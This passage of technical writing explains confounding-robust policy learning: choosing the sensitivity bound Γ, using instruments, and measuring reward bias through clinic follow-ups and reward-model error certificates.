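The decision changes at a Γ of about 1.43. The rare treatment's lower bound falls more as Γ increases because its patients are a smaller and possibly less typical group. If doctors had given A and B equally often, B would have the higher lower bound for every Γ. Similarly, the confidence level did not affect the decision when the counts were equal.

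*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the tightest bounds on a policy's value for a given limit on confounding. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) choose the policy with the best worst-case welfare or worst-case improvement, and show how the regret behaves in large samples. Both methods take the limit on confounding as an input. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), this limit "has to be chosen with domain knowledge".

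*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) suggests a way to choose an upper limit for Γ. The analyst leaves out a recorded fact, such as age, and measures how much the estimated chances of treatment change. If no unrecorded fact is likely to matter more than age, the result is a reasonable upper limit. This is better than guessing, but it still requires a judgement about facts that nobody recorded.

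Additional variables can sometimes replace Γ. An instrument is a variable that affects which treatment a patient gets but influences the outcome only through the treatment. The day's stock at the pharmacy might qualify. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, use instruments and related variables to recover the causal effect of each action, then build confidence sets around it and choose pessimistically. For bounded linear classes of fixed dimension, the loss falls at the usual rate of 1/√N. The confidence level applies to the intended quantity if the causal assumptions hold, but it doesn't include the chance that they fail. They could fail if the pharmacy was also short of staff on days when it was short of B, because the staff shortage might affect outcomes directly.

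These sets deal with how doctors assigned treatments and assume that the recorded outcome is the right one. The same idea can be applied to reviewers' systematic mistakes. Suppose a reply wins 75% of an unlimited number of comparisons, so its odds of winning are 3 to 1. If those mistakes could distort the odds by a factor of up to 3, the odds under the intended reward lie between 1 to 1 and 9 to 1. A pessimistic rule uses the lower end, where the odds are even, so it does not favor the reply. The confidence level does not determine whether the factor should be 3 or 1.1.

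### Measuring the bias

The clinic can get the missing number from data if it observes the intended reward in some cases. In the example with 10,000 records of each treatment, suppose it follows up a random group of patients on each treatment and measures their actual health on a scale from 0 to 1. About 880 patients per treatment give intervals of ±0.05 at δ = 0.05, which is enough for LCB to choose A with 95% confidence using the follow-up data alone. This is the original bandit problem again, with a reward the clinic trusts and a much smaller dataset.

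Checking a reward model for general use is harder. Afrin and Shihab propose a certificate that bounds the error shared by the members of an ensemble. It compares the ensemble's scores with two outside measures of quality, whose own errors must be uncorrelated. They tested it on maths problems, using the correct answer as one of the measures. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimated error variance was 0.017 and the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the bound was too loose to rule anything out. They calculate that a useful bound would need roughly 100,000 pairs.
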